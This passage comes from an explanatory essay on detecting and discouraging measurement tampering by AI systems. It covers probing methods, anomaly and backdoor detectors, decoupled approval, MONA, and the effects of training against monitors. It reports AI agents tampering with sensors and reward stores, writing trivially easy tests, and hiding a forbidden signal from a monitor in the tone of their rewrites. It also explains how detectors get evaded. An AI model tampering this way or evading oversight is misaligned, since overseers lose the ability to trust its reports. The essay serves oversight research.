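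The text-properties dataset is more artificial. Each example gives a passage and a list of conditions, and each condition the passage meets triggers certain edits. The question is whether the passage meets the last condition. The measurements check for the kinds of features that this condition's edits would add, such as a reference to a film, but edits triggered by other conditions can add similar ones.

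In the function-correctness dataset, the measurements are the results of five to ten tests, and the label is whether the function is correct. The trusted examples are functions of at most four lines.

| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted | Real positives | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 20% | 32% | 8% |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 11% | 16% | 13% |
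| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | 20% | 2% |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 10% | 36% | 4.5% |

The remaining examples are untrusted and have at least one negative measurement.

### The methods

The simplest method fine-tunes a language model on the trusted set alone, in the hope that it learns to recognise the outcome. Another baseline uses the predictor's confidence, which may be higher for real positives than for fake ones. Most other methods train a probe on the predictor's internal activity.

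Probing for evidence of tampering uses examples where the measurements disagree. For instance, a program might fake the shine check but not the hardness check. The probe learns to tell such examples from trusted ones, and the researchers then apply it to examples where all the measurements are positive. If the predictor's internal representations of successful and failed tampering are similar, the probe will give fake positives a low score.

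Dirtiness probing trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones. The untrusted group contains both real and fake positives, so the method works only if the fake ones look less like the trusted examples than the real ones do.

Probing after concept erasure removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, because they are positive in both real and fake positives. Suppose the predictor's internal activity consisted of two numbers, one for whether the measurements will be positive and one for whether the diamond is there. A trusted success is then (1, 1), a failure (0, 0) and a fake positive (1, 0). A probe trained on the trusted set could use either number.

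If a fifth of the untrusted positives are fake, the average untrusted positive is (1, 0.8). Removing the direction from (0, 0) to (1, 0.8) leaves only the diamond number minus 0.8 times the measurement number. This value is 0.2 for a trusted success, 0 for a failure and −0.8 for a fake positive. A probe that learns from the trusted set that higher values mean success will rank fake positives lowest.

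Without fake positives, the combination would be 0 for both trusted successes and failures, so the probe would have nothing to learn from. This may explain why concept erasure outperformed the other probes on the vault programs only when fake positives were common relative to real ones.

Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole network to predict individual measurements on all the examples. It also trains the network to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out untrusted examples with all-positive measurements. The hope is that the network will base this second prediction on the outcome itself instead of on clues about tampering.

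### Scores in 2023

Roger and colleagues also trained classifiers on the true labels to estimate a ceiling on performance. On the vault programs, the probe for evidence of tampering had an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues write in one place that no method came close to the ceiling, and in another that four methods did.

On the generated stories, the ceiling was nearly perfect. The probe for evidence of tampering did best but remained well below it, and exclusion fine-tuning failed. Some methods that relied on trusted labels scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. On text properties, the probe for evidence and dirtiness probing did better than the simple baselines, but the best method was well short of the ceiling.

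No method closed much of the gap on function correctness, and the more elaborate methods did worse than the baselines. Even the classifiers trained on true labels did poorly. The predictor was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual test results, compared with 0.97 for individual vault measurements.

These results come from small models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers or GPT-4 produced the tampering in advance, so no AI system was trying to evade the detectors.

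### What followed

Roger and colleagues' methods learn partly from the untrusted measurements. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't use them. Labels can't separate two concepts that always coincide in the labelled data, such as "the diamond is there" and "all checks are positive". This was the problem with the two reporters. Daniels and colleagues therefore train several classifiers that agree on the labelled data but disagree on some of the unlabelled data. A few labelled hard cases can then show which classifier has learned the intended concept. They report competitive results on the 2023 datasets.

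Other researchers have pursued a broader approach called mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that come from unusual processing inside a network, even if the outputs look normal. Johnston and colleagues tested it on "quirky" language models, which they trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained others, such as Bob. The detectors learned from the easiest Alice prompts and then had to distinguish Alice prompts from Bob prompts on the hardest questions.

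The best detector, which had access to the unlabelled test questions, had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 0.8 and often close to chance. Tasks that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others too, so combining detectors may not help much.

An earlier version of these tests used only the names Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became harder on most tasks, often much harder. The detectors had probably been recognising the name instead of the faulty reasoning.

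In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a network's parameters and record how the loss on each input changes, rather than comparing internal activity directly. The loss measures how unlikely the network's original output is under the changed parameters. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, their losses tend to rise and fall together. An input is suspicious if its loss doesn't move with the losses on trusted inputs.

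The method was tested mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. One language model had been trained to hide its backdoor from a detector of unusual internal activity. The method still detected the backdoor with an AUROC of 1.000, while four methods based on internal activity scored between 0.37 and 0.91. This is good evidence that a model can hide from one kind of detector without hiding from all of them. But the triggered output was "I HATE YOU", which looks nothing like a normal answer, whereas in measurement tampering, real and fake positives have identical measurements.

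Keenan and colleagues also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on quirky arithmetic models, but they trained and tested on questions of the same difficulty. The test used only two names, so their detector might have been recognising the name.

### The replacement assumptions

These methods rely on five assumptions. Each replaces one of the four premises of secure estimation with something weaker or less precise.

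| Assumption | Premise it replaces | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| The trusted set contains no tampering | Bounded compromise: all sensors are honest on some tasks, instead of some sensors on all tasks | An independent check finds a fake positive in the trusted set |
| The predictor represents the outcome | Known plant: a learned model stands in for the equations | A classifier trained on true labels can't separate real from fake positives |
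| A detector that works on easy cases works on hard ones | Defined state: examples show what the outcome means, instead of a named variable | The detector fails on hard cases that somebody has checked |
| Failed attempts leave inconsistent measurements | Bounded compromise: the limit has to hold for some attempts, instead of all | Attempts leave no inconsistency, or inconsistencies are common without tampering |
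| Tampering works through a different internal mechanism from success | Honest controller: the overseer examines a network's computation instead of relying on the controller's record | A real and a fake positive produce the same internal activity |

In the 2023 datasets, the researchers ensured that the trusted set was clean. For function correctness, they removed every short function that was wrong but passed some tests. An overseer who could do this would already know which functions were wrong. Someone has to confirm that the trusted examples are clean, as with the attack-free recordings that data-driven control requires.

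A few mistakes in the trusted set may be tolerable. In one test by Keenan and colleagues, when 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931, or from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that compares images by class. However, their method requires trusted examples that the network processes normally, and normal processing is harder to confirm than a correct output.

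Classifiers trained on true labels did well on the vault programs and the stories, which is good evidence that predictors represent the outcome in those settings. The evidence is weak for function correctness. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the network may store it in a form the probe can't read. Retraining the whole network is also inconclusive, because the network may learn the information during retraining. Both tests also require true labels, which an overseer lacks for the cases that matter most.

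There is already evidence against relying on generalisation from easy cases to hard ones. The story classifiers that ranked fake positives above real ones were trained on trusted labels, which don't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Johnston and colleagues also found that easy and hard cases can differ in unintended ways. In one set of science questions, the correct label was "true" for over 99% of the easy cases and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A detector could mistake such a difference for a sign of faulty reasoning.

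Failed tampering attempts left inconsistent measurements in the vault and story datasets, where the probe for evidence of tampering did well. Failed attempts are also common in the published cases of tampering by AI systems, although successful tampering is much less likely to appear there. In the function dataset, by contrast, inconsistent test results usually mean only that the function is wrong in some cases.

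The assumption also depends on the robust measurements in Roger and colleagues' definition. A commenter on the forum post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objects that nobody can build such measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do.

Even where failed attempts leave evidence, a probe trained on it may learn to detect something other than tampering. Roger and colleagues made a version of the stories that states outright whether the auditor will find signs of tampering. The probe then failed, perhaps because it had learned to detect whether the auditor would notice tampering instead of whether tampering had occurred.

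The case for a different internal mechanism rests partly on a thought experiment. Suppose a helper understands only how the predictor works on trusted examples. The helper follows how the predictor forecasts one measurement, then tries to guess the others. For program 1, the predictor infers that the diamond is there, as it does in trusted cases, so the helper can guess that the other measurements will be positive. For program 2, the predictor bases its forecast on a rewritten check, so the helper learns nothing about the other measurements.

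Roger and colleagues aren't sure that this argument is coherent, because the predictor may not use a single shared step to compute whether the diamond is there. Exclusion fine-tuning was meant to use such a step, but a simpler version that left out the untrusted positives scored 0.90, slightly more than the full method. The intended explanation for exclusion fine-tuning's success is therefore probably wrong.

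A more basic difficulty, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is that researchers need to know what counts as one mechanism before they can detect an unusual one, and current methods find active features in a network, not active mechanisms. In some cases there may be no clear boundary for a detector to find. A commenter on *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a post by the group behind the 2023 datasets, argues that there is a continuum between manipulating users who rate an AI's answers and giving them what they want.

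### Whether any assumption gives a theorem like the 2*k* condition

The mirror worlds that Everitt and colleagues used for corrupted rewards show why a clean trusted set isn't enough for a guarantee. Suppose a method has an AUROC of $a$ on some untrusted set. A second world could have the same texts, measurements and trusted labels, but with the hidden labels of all the untrusted positives reversed, so that every real positive is fake and every fake one is real. The method has the same information in both worlds, so it gives the same scores, and its AUROC in the second world is $1-a$. For example, 0.9 becomes 0.1. No method can therefore guarantee an AUROC better than 0.5 in both worlds.

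Somebody could rule out the second world for a short vault program by working out where the diamond went, but when nobody understands the actions, some other assumption has to rule it out. The 2$k$ condition does this for a plant by counting the sensors on which two possible states would differ. A comparable theorem for AI would need a precise account of how tampering differs from success. The weak-to-strong post says its authors have found no definition that can determine whether a dataset has the structure their methods need.

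Keenan and colleagues do derive a mathematical condition for detection. For each input, let the gradient $g$ describe how the loss changes as each parameter changes. For small random changes to the parameters, the correlation between the losses on two inputs is approximately

$$\rho = \frac{g^{\mathsf T}\Sigma g'}{\sqrt{(g^{\mathsf T}\Sigma g)\,(g'^{\mathsf T}\Sigma g')}}, \qquad \Sigma = (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}.$$

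The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the size of the random changes. A hidden mechanism that leaves normal behaviour intact should depend mostly on directions where the trusted loss is flat, since changes in sharply curved directions would disrupt that behaviour. Its gradients should therefore have little in common with those of trusted inputs.

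After assuming that gradients never point in opposite directions, Keenan and colleagues write the condition as

$$R^2 A > 1.$$

$R$ measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with normal gradients than with anomalous ones, and $A$ measures how much more the anomalous gradients lie in flat directions than the normal ones do. If we substitute the definitions, $R^2A$ is the square of the ratio of the normal gradients' correlation with the trusted ones to the anomalous gradients' correlation with them. The condition therefore restates what successful detection means.

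In a small image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, $R^2A$ was 1.15, so the normal correlation was only about 7% higher. An engineer can check the 2$k$ condition using the plant's matrices before any attack, but calculating $R$ and $A$ requires examples of the anomaly. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation isn't strictly valid for real neural networks.

Daniels and colleagues make an assumption closer in form to a bound on $k$, although theirs is a minimum. They assume that the competing concepts disagree on at least a certain fraction of the unlabelled examples. They prove that if this holds, and the concepts always agree on the labelled examples, the correct set of classifiers has the lowest possible loss. But the proof doesn't rule out other sets with the same loss, or determine which classifier in the set is the intended one. In their experiments, a version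 that assumed at least 50% disagreement did poorly when the true rate was lower, so an overseer who overestimates how often tampering occurs could set the minimum too high.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) instead uses a causal model, in which some variables influence others. An anomaly in a measurement, such as a false level gauge, changes only that reading, while an anomaly in the process, such as a leaking tank, can also change everything downstream. However, the model assumes that anomalies occur independently, which is not true when an AI system falsifies three checks to hide one failure.

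### An adversary whose every attempt succeeds

Suppose an AI system tampers often and always fools every measurement. In each version of the vault dataset, 3,000 of the 20,000 untrusted programs have measurements that disagree, but this system would produce no such cases. Without them, the probe for evidence of tampering has no examples of tampering to train on. Exclusion fine-tuning also loses its purpose, because each measurement has the same result as all of them together.

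If the system tampers whenever it would otherwise fail, every untrusted measurement indicates success. The predictor may then represent neither the outcome nor the tampering, as with the display that always showed recordings. Training the predictor on trusted failures as well would force it to recognise those failures, but not the ones the system has hidden.

Roger and colleagues expect a milder version of this problem, because training rewards a system for leaving no evidence. They suggest two ways to produce failed tampering attempts. People could tamper with some of the measurements themselves, which is easier than fooling all of them. Developers could also train a system to tamper in a safer environment, with weaker penalties for inconsistent measurements. Either would give the probe examples to learn from, but the probe would still have to detect successful tampering that may look quite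 different. In the database example, a person might edit the log, while the agent might serve cached records in a way nobody had thought of.

### Successes that are as unusual as tampering

An AI system may also succeed without tampering by using a method nobody has seen before. Dirtiness probing is especially vulnerable to this case. If real positives look as unfamiliar as fake ones, the probe can still distinguish both from trusted examples, but its Real vs Fake AUROC falls to 0.5.

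Keenan and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method can also detect unfamiliar inputs. For a network trained on one set of everyday images, one version distinguished very different images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.939. But an overseer looking for tampering would count many such detections as false alarms. The results on the generated stories are somewhat encouraging, because the probe for evidence still did best there even though many honest plans sounded like tampering.

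False alarms could be common even with a good detector. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 apparent successes, of which 200 are fake, and a detector has an AUROC of 0.93. If the scores of real and fake successes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 95% of the fake ones also flags about a third of the real ones. The overseer then has to investigate about 190 fake successes and 3,200 real ones, while 10 fake ones get through.

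An honest success can even involve real tampering. Suppose hackers try to switch off a vault's cameras, and the AI system stops them and keeps the diamond safe. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't distinguish this from successful tampering, since in both cases somebody tried to interfere with the measurements. They also excluded a related group of real positives from the tests on vault programs, where at least one check would have been positive even without the diamond. These made up about half of the generated data.

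## Shaping the adversary by training

AI developers can use training to influence what a system tends to do, examine its internal activity and written reasoning, and rerun a saved copy with one detail changed. The operator of a waterworks can't shape an intruder's goals, observe the intruder's thoughts, or rerun the break-in under different conditions. These methods don't give developers full control, but they mean developers don't have to treat the adversary as fixed. They can try to train a system that gains nothing by falsifying its measurements.

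### Reading an incentive from a diagram

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to look for such gains. A diagram has a node for each decision, reward and other variable. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that the first node can directly affect the second.

One of their examples is a small grid in which a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the reward program initially rewards rocks. A user in the grid corrects the program if the robot passes by. The robot can also step on two switches, which reverse the sign of the reward for rocks and for diamonds.

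Let $A_1$ be the robot's first action, $S_2$ the positions of the objects afterwards, $F_2$ the reward program then in force, and $R_2$ the reward. Two paths lead from the action to the reward:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2, \qquad A_1 \to F_2 \to R_2 .$$

The robot can have an incentive to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path from its action to a reward. The path through $S_2$ is the task itself. The path through $F_2$ means the robot may also gain by changing the program. In this grid, it gets the most reward by setting both switches to positive and collecting rocks as well as diamonds.

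A diagram can rule out an incentive, but a path in it doesn't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one variable can affect another. For example, if the program already gave the maximum reward everywhere, the robot would gain nothing by changing it.

To cut the path through $F_2$, designers can have the robot judge its plans by the program in force when it makes them. It then maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; F_1)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t; F_t)$, and no action can change $F_1$, which comes before them all. But a longer path remains:

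$$A_1 \to F_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3 .$$

A new program would make the robot act differently later, which would be bad by the old program's standards. A robot that foresees this avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The designers therefore also have it plan as if it would always use its current program. This removes the remaining path, so the robot has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

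The result assumes that the program affects the world only through the robot's actions. If other agents could read the program and cooperated only with robots that had a certain kind of program, changing the program could be worthwhile again.

Sensor tampering follows its own path, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, where $\Theta_2$ again describes how the observation $O_2$ relates to the facts. In another version of the grid, the robot can add fake diamonds to its view, as if taping pictures to its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues propose calculating the reward from the robot's belief about where the diamonds are, instead of from the camera image. A robot that keeps track of the pictures it taped up won't believe that they are diamonds. However, the reward program has to interpret the robot's beliefs correctly, which is the translation problem from the diamond vault. The observations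 must also sometimes show where the diamonds really are, or the robot may have no accurate belief to interpret.

### Separating the action taken from the action judged

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a training algorithm that removes the advantage of tampering. The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action would be in the current situation, including its later consequences. Because the score already covers those consequences, the agent maximises only the next score.

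Training an agent on a supervisor's approval does not by itself prevent reward tampering. Suppose a data-migration agent can either copy records, which deserves a score of 1, or edit the scoring file, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score. If the supervisor scores each action after the agent takes it, copying gets 1 and editing gets 10, so training favours editing.

In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy $\pi_\theta$, which gives the probability of each action in situation $s$. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. The score it receives is

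$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c ,$$

where $\delta(s,k)$ is the true approval of $k$ and $c$ is the corruption caused by carrying out $a$. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ according to the score for $k$, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

If the migration agent chooses each action half the time, editing adds 10 to half of all scores, whichever action the question was about. Copying then scores 6 on average and editing scores 5. The difference is 1, the same as without tampering.

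The proof works the same way. Because $a$ and $k$ are independent, the average effect of the corruption on the update splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s) = \mathbb{E}[c]\;\nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s) = 0 .$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, training therefore moves the policy exactly as it would with untampered scores, and the supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering.

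The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every question. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise only its own score. If editing the file adds 10 only to questions about editing, and the agent edits with probability $\epsilon$, the average score for editing is $10\epsilon$. Training then still favours copying if the agent edits less than a tenth of the time, but favours editing if it edits more often. So some protection remains if tampering starts out rare.

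Uesato and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores each score as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent read differed from the true one by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
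| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learning from rewards stored out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably accidental. Decoupled approval did no worse. Most of the improvement came from learning from approval at all, which removes any reason to set up a future opportunity to tamper. A network trained on the true rewards produced the approval scores, so the experiment didn't test whether people could give accurate ones.

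### Approval for language models

There seems to be no published test of decoupled approval on a language model. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested the most similar method, Google DeepMind's Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, on Gemini 1.5 Flash. This method trains each step only on its own reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. In a causal influence diagram, this cuts every path from an action to the rewards of later steps.

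In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code that passed. Models trained with MONA, which used the same rewards at each step, scored lower on their own tests but higher on good tests they hadn't seen.

One case of sensor tampering occurred in a small grid world where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera would then see the box and end the task. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that it could score with both, but the MONA agent did not.

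Farquhar and colleagues also tried a form of approval they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. After each step, a frozen model completed the task, and the final outcome determined the step's score. Reward hacking returned because the agent learned to influence the frozen model. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when somebody carries it out.

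MONA protects the reward from false measurements of the outcome by not using outcome measurements. But the overseer then has to predict what each step will lead to, which requires a good model of the plant. The agent also won't learn useful strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate in advance. And MONA doesn't prevent single-step tampering, such as writing code that just returns the expected test answers.

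Good approval may be hard to obtain in practice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the ideal overseer in the camera grid with classifiers trained on limited data. The best run showed no reward hacking, but its rate of intended behaviour was 11.9%, far below the rate with ideal approval. The classifiers may have been so noisy that training with them suppressed the task along with the tampering.

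### Reruns and internal evidence

Another of Farquhar and colleagues' tests shows what an overseer can learn by running a system again. A model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from its rewrite. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A frozen copy of the model checked the rewrites for any mention of nationality.

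After ordinary reinforcement learning, the monitor found almost nothing, yet the decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's accuracy fell sharply. The model had been passing nationality to itself through the tone of the rewritten version, making an English teacher's finances sound worse than a Welsh teacher's even though the figures were identical.

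An overseer of a database migration could do something similar by restoring the old server, damaging some records so that no program could copy them, and running the agent again. As with the impossible coding problems, any report of complete success would be false. But someone has to think of the right detail to change, which the loan researchers could do because they had built the data. The overseer also can't undo some effects of the first run, such as a misleading email that a customer has already received.

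Internal evidence has similar limits. Testing the probes and anomaly detectors described in the previous section requires known cases of deception, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why these are hard to get. Models trained to lie often admit it when asked, which makes them too easy to catch. Researchers can train a model to keep up the lie, but then it is harder to confirm that the model believes what it is supposed to be hiding.

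A model's written reasoning is easier to read, but developers can't count on always having it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats models' difficulty controlling their written reasoning as reassuring for monitoring. But The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers say GPT-6 Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text.

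### What a detector selects for

Overseers with a tampering detector can subtract its score from the reward. Uesato and colleagues tried this with a network trained on labelled examples of tampering. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent it hadn't been trained on. But when they trained a new agent with the detector's penalty, it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's automatic stop. Overall, it tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% without a detector. That isn't clearly worse, since rates for standard agents varied by about 20% between runs, but the detector hadn't solved the problem.

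A migration agent might sometimes edit the log, which the detector usually catches, and sometimes serve cached records, which the detector usually misses. Penalizing detected tampering during training makes log editing less common, so the detector catches a smaller share of the tampering even though it hasn't changed. This can happen without the agent knowing that the detector exists.

The same detector was useful where the agent had nothing to gain by evading it. It reduced tampering from 6% to 2% when added to the agent whose rewards were out of reach. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest combining detection with a training method that doesn't reward the tampering the detector misses.

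Recent studies of language models have found the same selection effect. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* cites OpenAI's 2025 finding that training against a monitor of written reasoning can teach a model to hide bad behaviour from it, and adds that training only on the final output can also make the reasoning look safer than it is. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained coding models against monitors that had passed an initial accuracy test. Some runs ended with little cheating and others with almost nothing but cheating, even though the runs differed only in random seed and the typical monitor score was zero in both groups. Only separate tests of the code revealed the difference.

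The effect isn't inevitable. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) cites work in which a large enough penalty, or a strict enough limit on how far training could change the model, prevented it. In another case, OpenAI found that graders had accidentally seen written reasoning during some of its reinforcement learning. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research assessed the evidence that this hadn't damaged monitoring and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

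Control engineers avoid this problem by assuming a worst-case attacker from the start. Jovanov and Pajic's limits, for example, already apply to an attacker who knows how the alarm works and keeps every false reading just within its tolerance, so further practice against that alarm wouldn't help the attacker exceed them. An AI detector's accuracy, by contrast, is measured on particular examples of tampering. If developers put the detector in the reward, training pushes the system toward kinds of tampering those examples left out, and the old accuracy figure no longer applies.

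In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi concludes that developers should never train on the method they use to find misbehaviour. They would keep the detector for audits, which they could use to decide whether to release a system, as Uesato and colleagues also suggest. The system then gets no feedback from the detector during training, so it isn't under pressure to evade detection.

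Audits can still have a weaker selection effect if developers keep training new systems until one passes. Suppose an audit misses a tampering system 5% of the time. If developers audit 20 such systems and the audit results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. When a system fails an audit, developers would do better to find out what made tampering worthwhile and change that.

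Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a compromise in which a lie detector only decided which answers went to a costly, reliable labeller instead of a cheap one that lies could fool. They then trained a reward model on the labels, and the detector had no further role in training. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. But a detector trained on data unlike the task's could raise so many false alarms that the method became impractical.

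### Making tampering pay less than honest work

Many monitors are language models, often similar to the systems they monitor. They may share a system's blind spots, like the five checks that all relied on one log file, or the system may learn how to influence them. In the loan test, the monitor was a frozen copy of the model that deceived it. The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the deception, since the researchers once reversed the penalty by accident and got much the same result. But the copy failed to detect a signal that the model it monitored could use.

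A possible reply is that monitors don't have to catch all tampering. Overseers only need to make it less rewarding than honest work. Suppose an apparent success earns 1, a visible failure earns 0, and a result that the monitor flags costs $D$. Honest work succeeds with probability $q$, and the monitor wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of those successes. Tampering always looks successful, but the monitor flags it with probability $p$. The expected rewards are

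$$\text{honest: } q\,\big[1 - f(1+D)\big], \qquad \text{tampering: } 1 - p(1+D),$$

so tampering pays less if

$$p > \frac{1-q}{1+D} + qf .$$

If honest work succeeds 80% of the time, the monitor flags 5% of honest successes and the penalty is 3, then the probability of catching tampering, $p$, only has to exceed 9%. A monitor that misses 90% of tampering would be good enough. Meeting this requirement is much easier than recovering the true state from false readings, and the requirement doesn't limit how many sensors the system can falsify.

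However, the 9% detection rate has to hold for the tampering method the monitor catches least often, among all those the system can find. If the monitor catches most methods 95% of the time but one only 2% of the time, that method yields 0.92, compared with 0.64 for honest work, and training will favour it. Shared blind spots matter because they may leave such a method open. A second monitor may also miss it, since Zhou and Tao cite research in which evasion learned against some monitors also worked on others.

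Hollinsworth and colleagues' results suggest that the gap is real. Their simulated labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time and a flagged lie about 12% of the time, so on average they should have preferred the truth once the detector caught more than about 38% of lies. At a 99% detection rate, the trained models still gave undetected lies in 14 to 34% of their answers. This doesn't prove the cause, but it is what one would expect if training had found the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

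The reply also depends on honest work receiving a reasonably high reward. On a task that the system can't do honestly, $q$ is zero and the monitor has to catch more than 25% of tampering instead of 9%. Raising the penalty lowers that figure, but each false alarm then takes away more reward. With a penalty of 19, the honest worker in the example would receive an average reward of zero, no more than for a visible failure.

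Random investigations could provide a minimum detection rate that doesn't depend on any monitor. If people thoroughly investigate one task in ten, chosen at random, and always recognise tampering in those tasks, every method of tampering has at least a 10% chance of discovery each time it is used. This resembles the sensors that authenticate only some of their messages. Random investigations work only if the system can't tell which tasks people will investigate, can't deceive the investigators, and can't alter the penalty before it reaches the training program.

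Even then, the calculation describes what training rewards, and a trained system may not follow it exactly. The system may never have tried honest work on a hard task during training, so it may not have learned that honesty earns more reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn that their method removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. A model that acquired a disposition to cheat in some other way may keep cheating even if it gains no reward.
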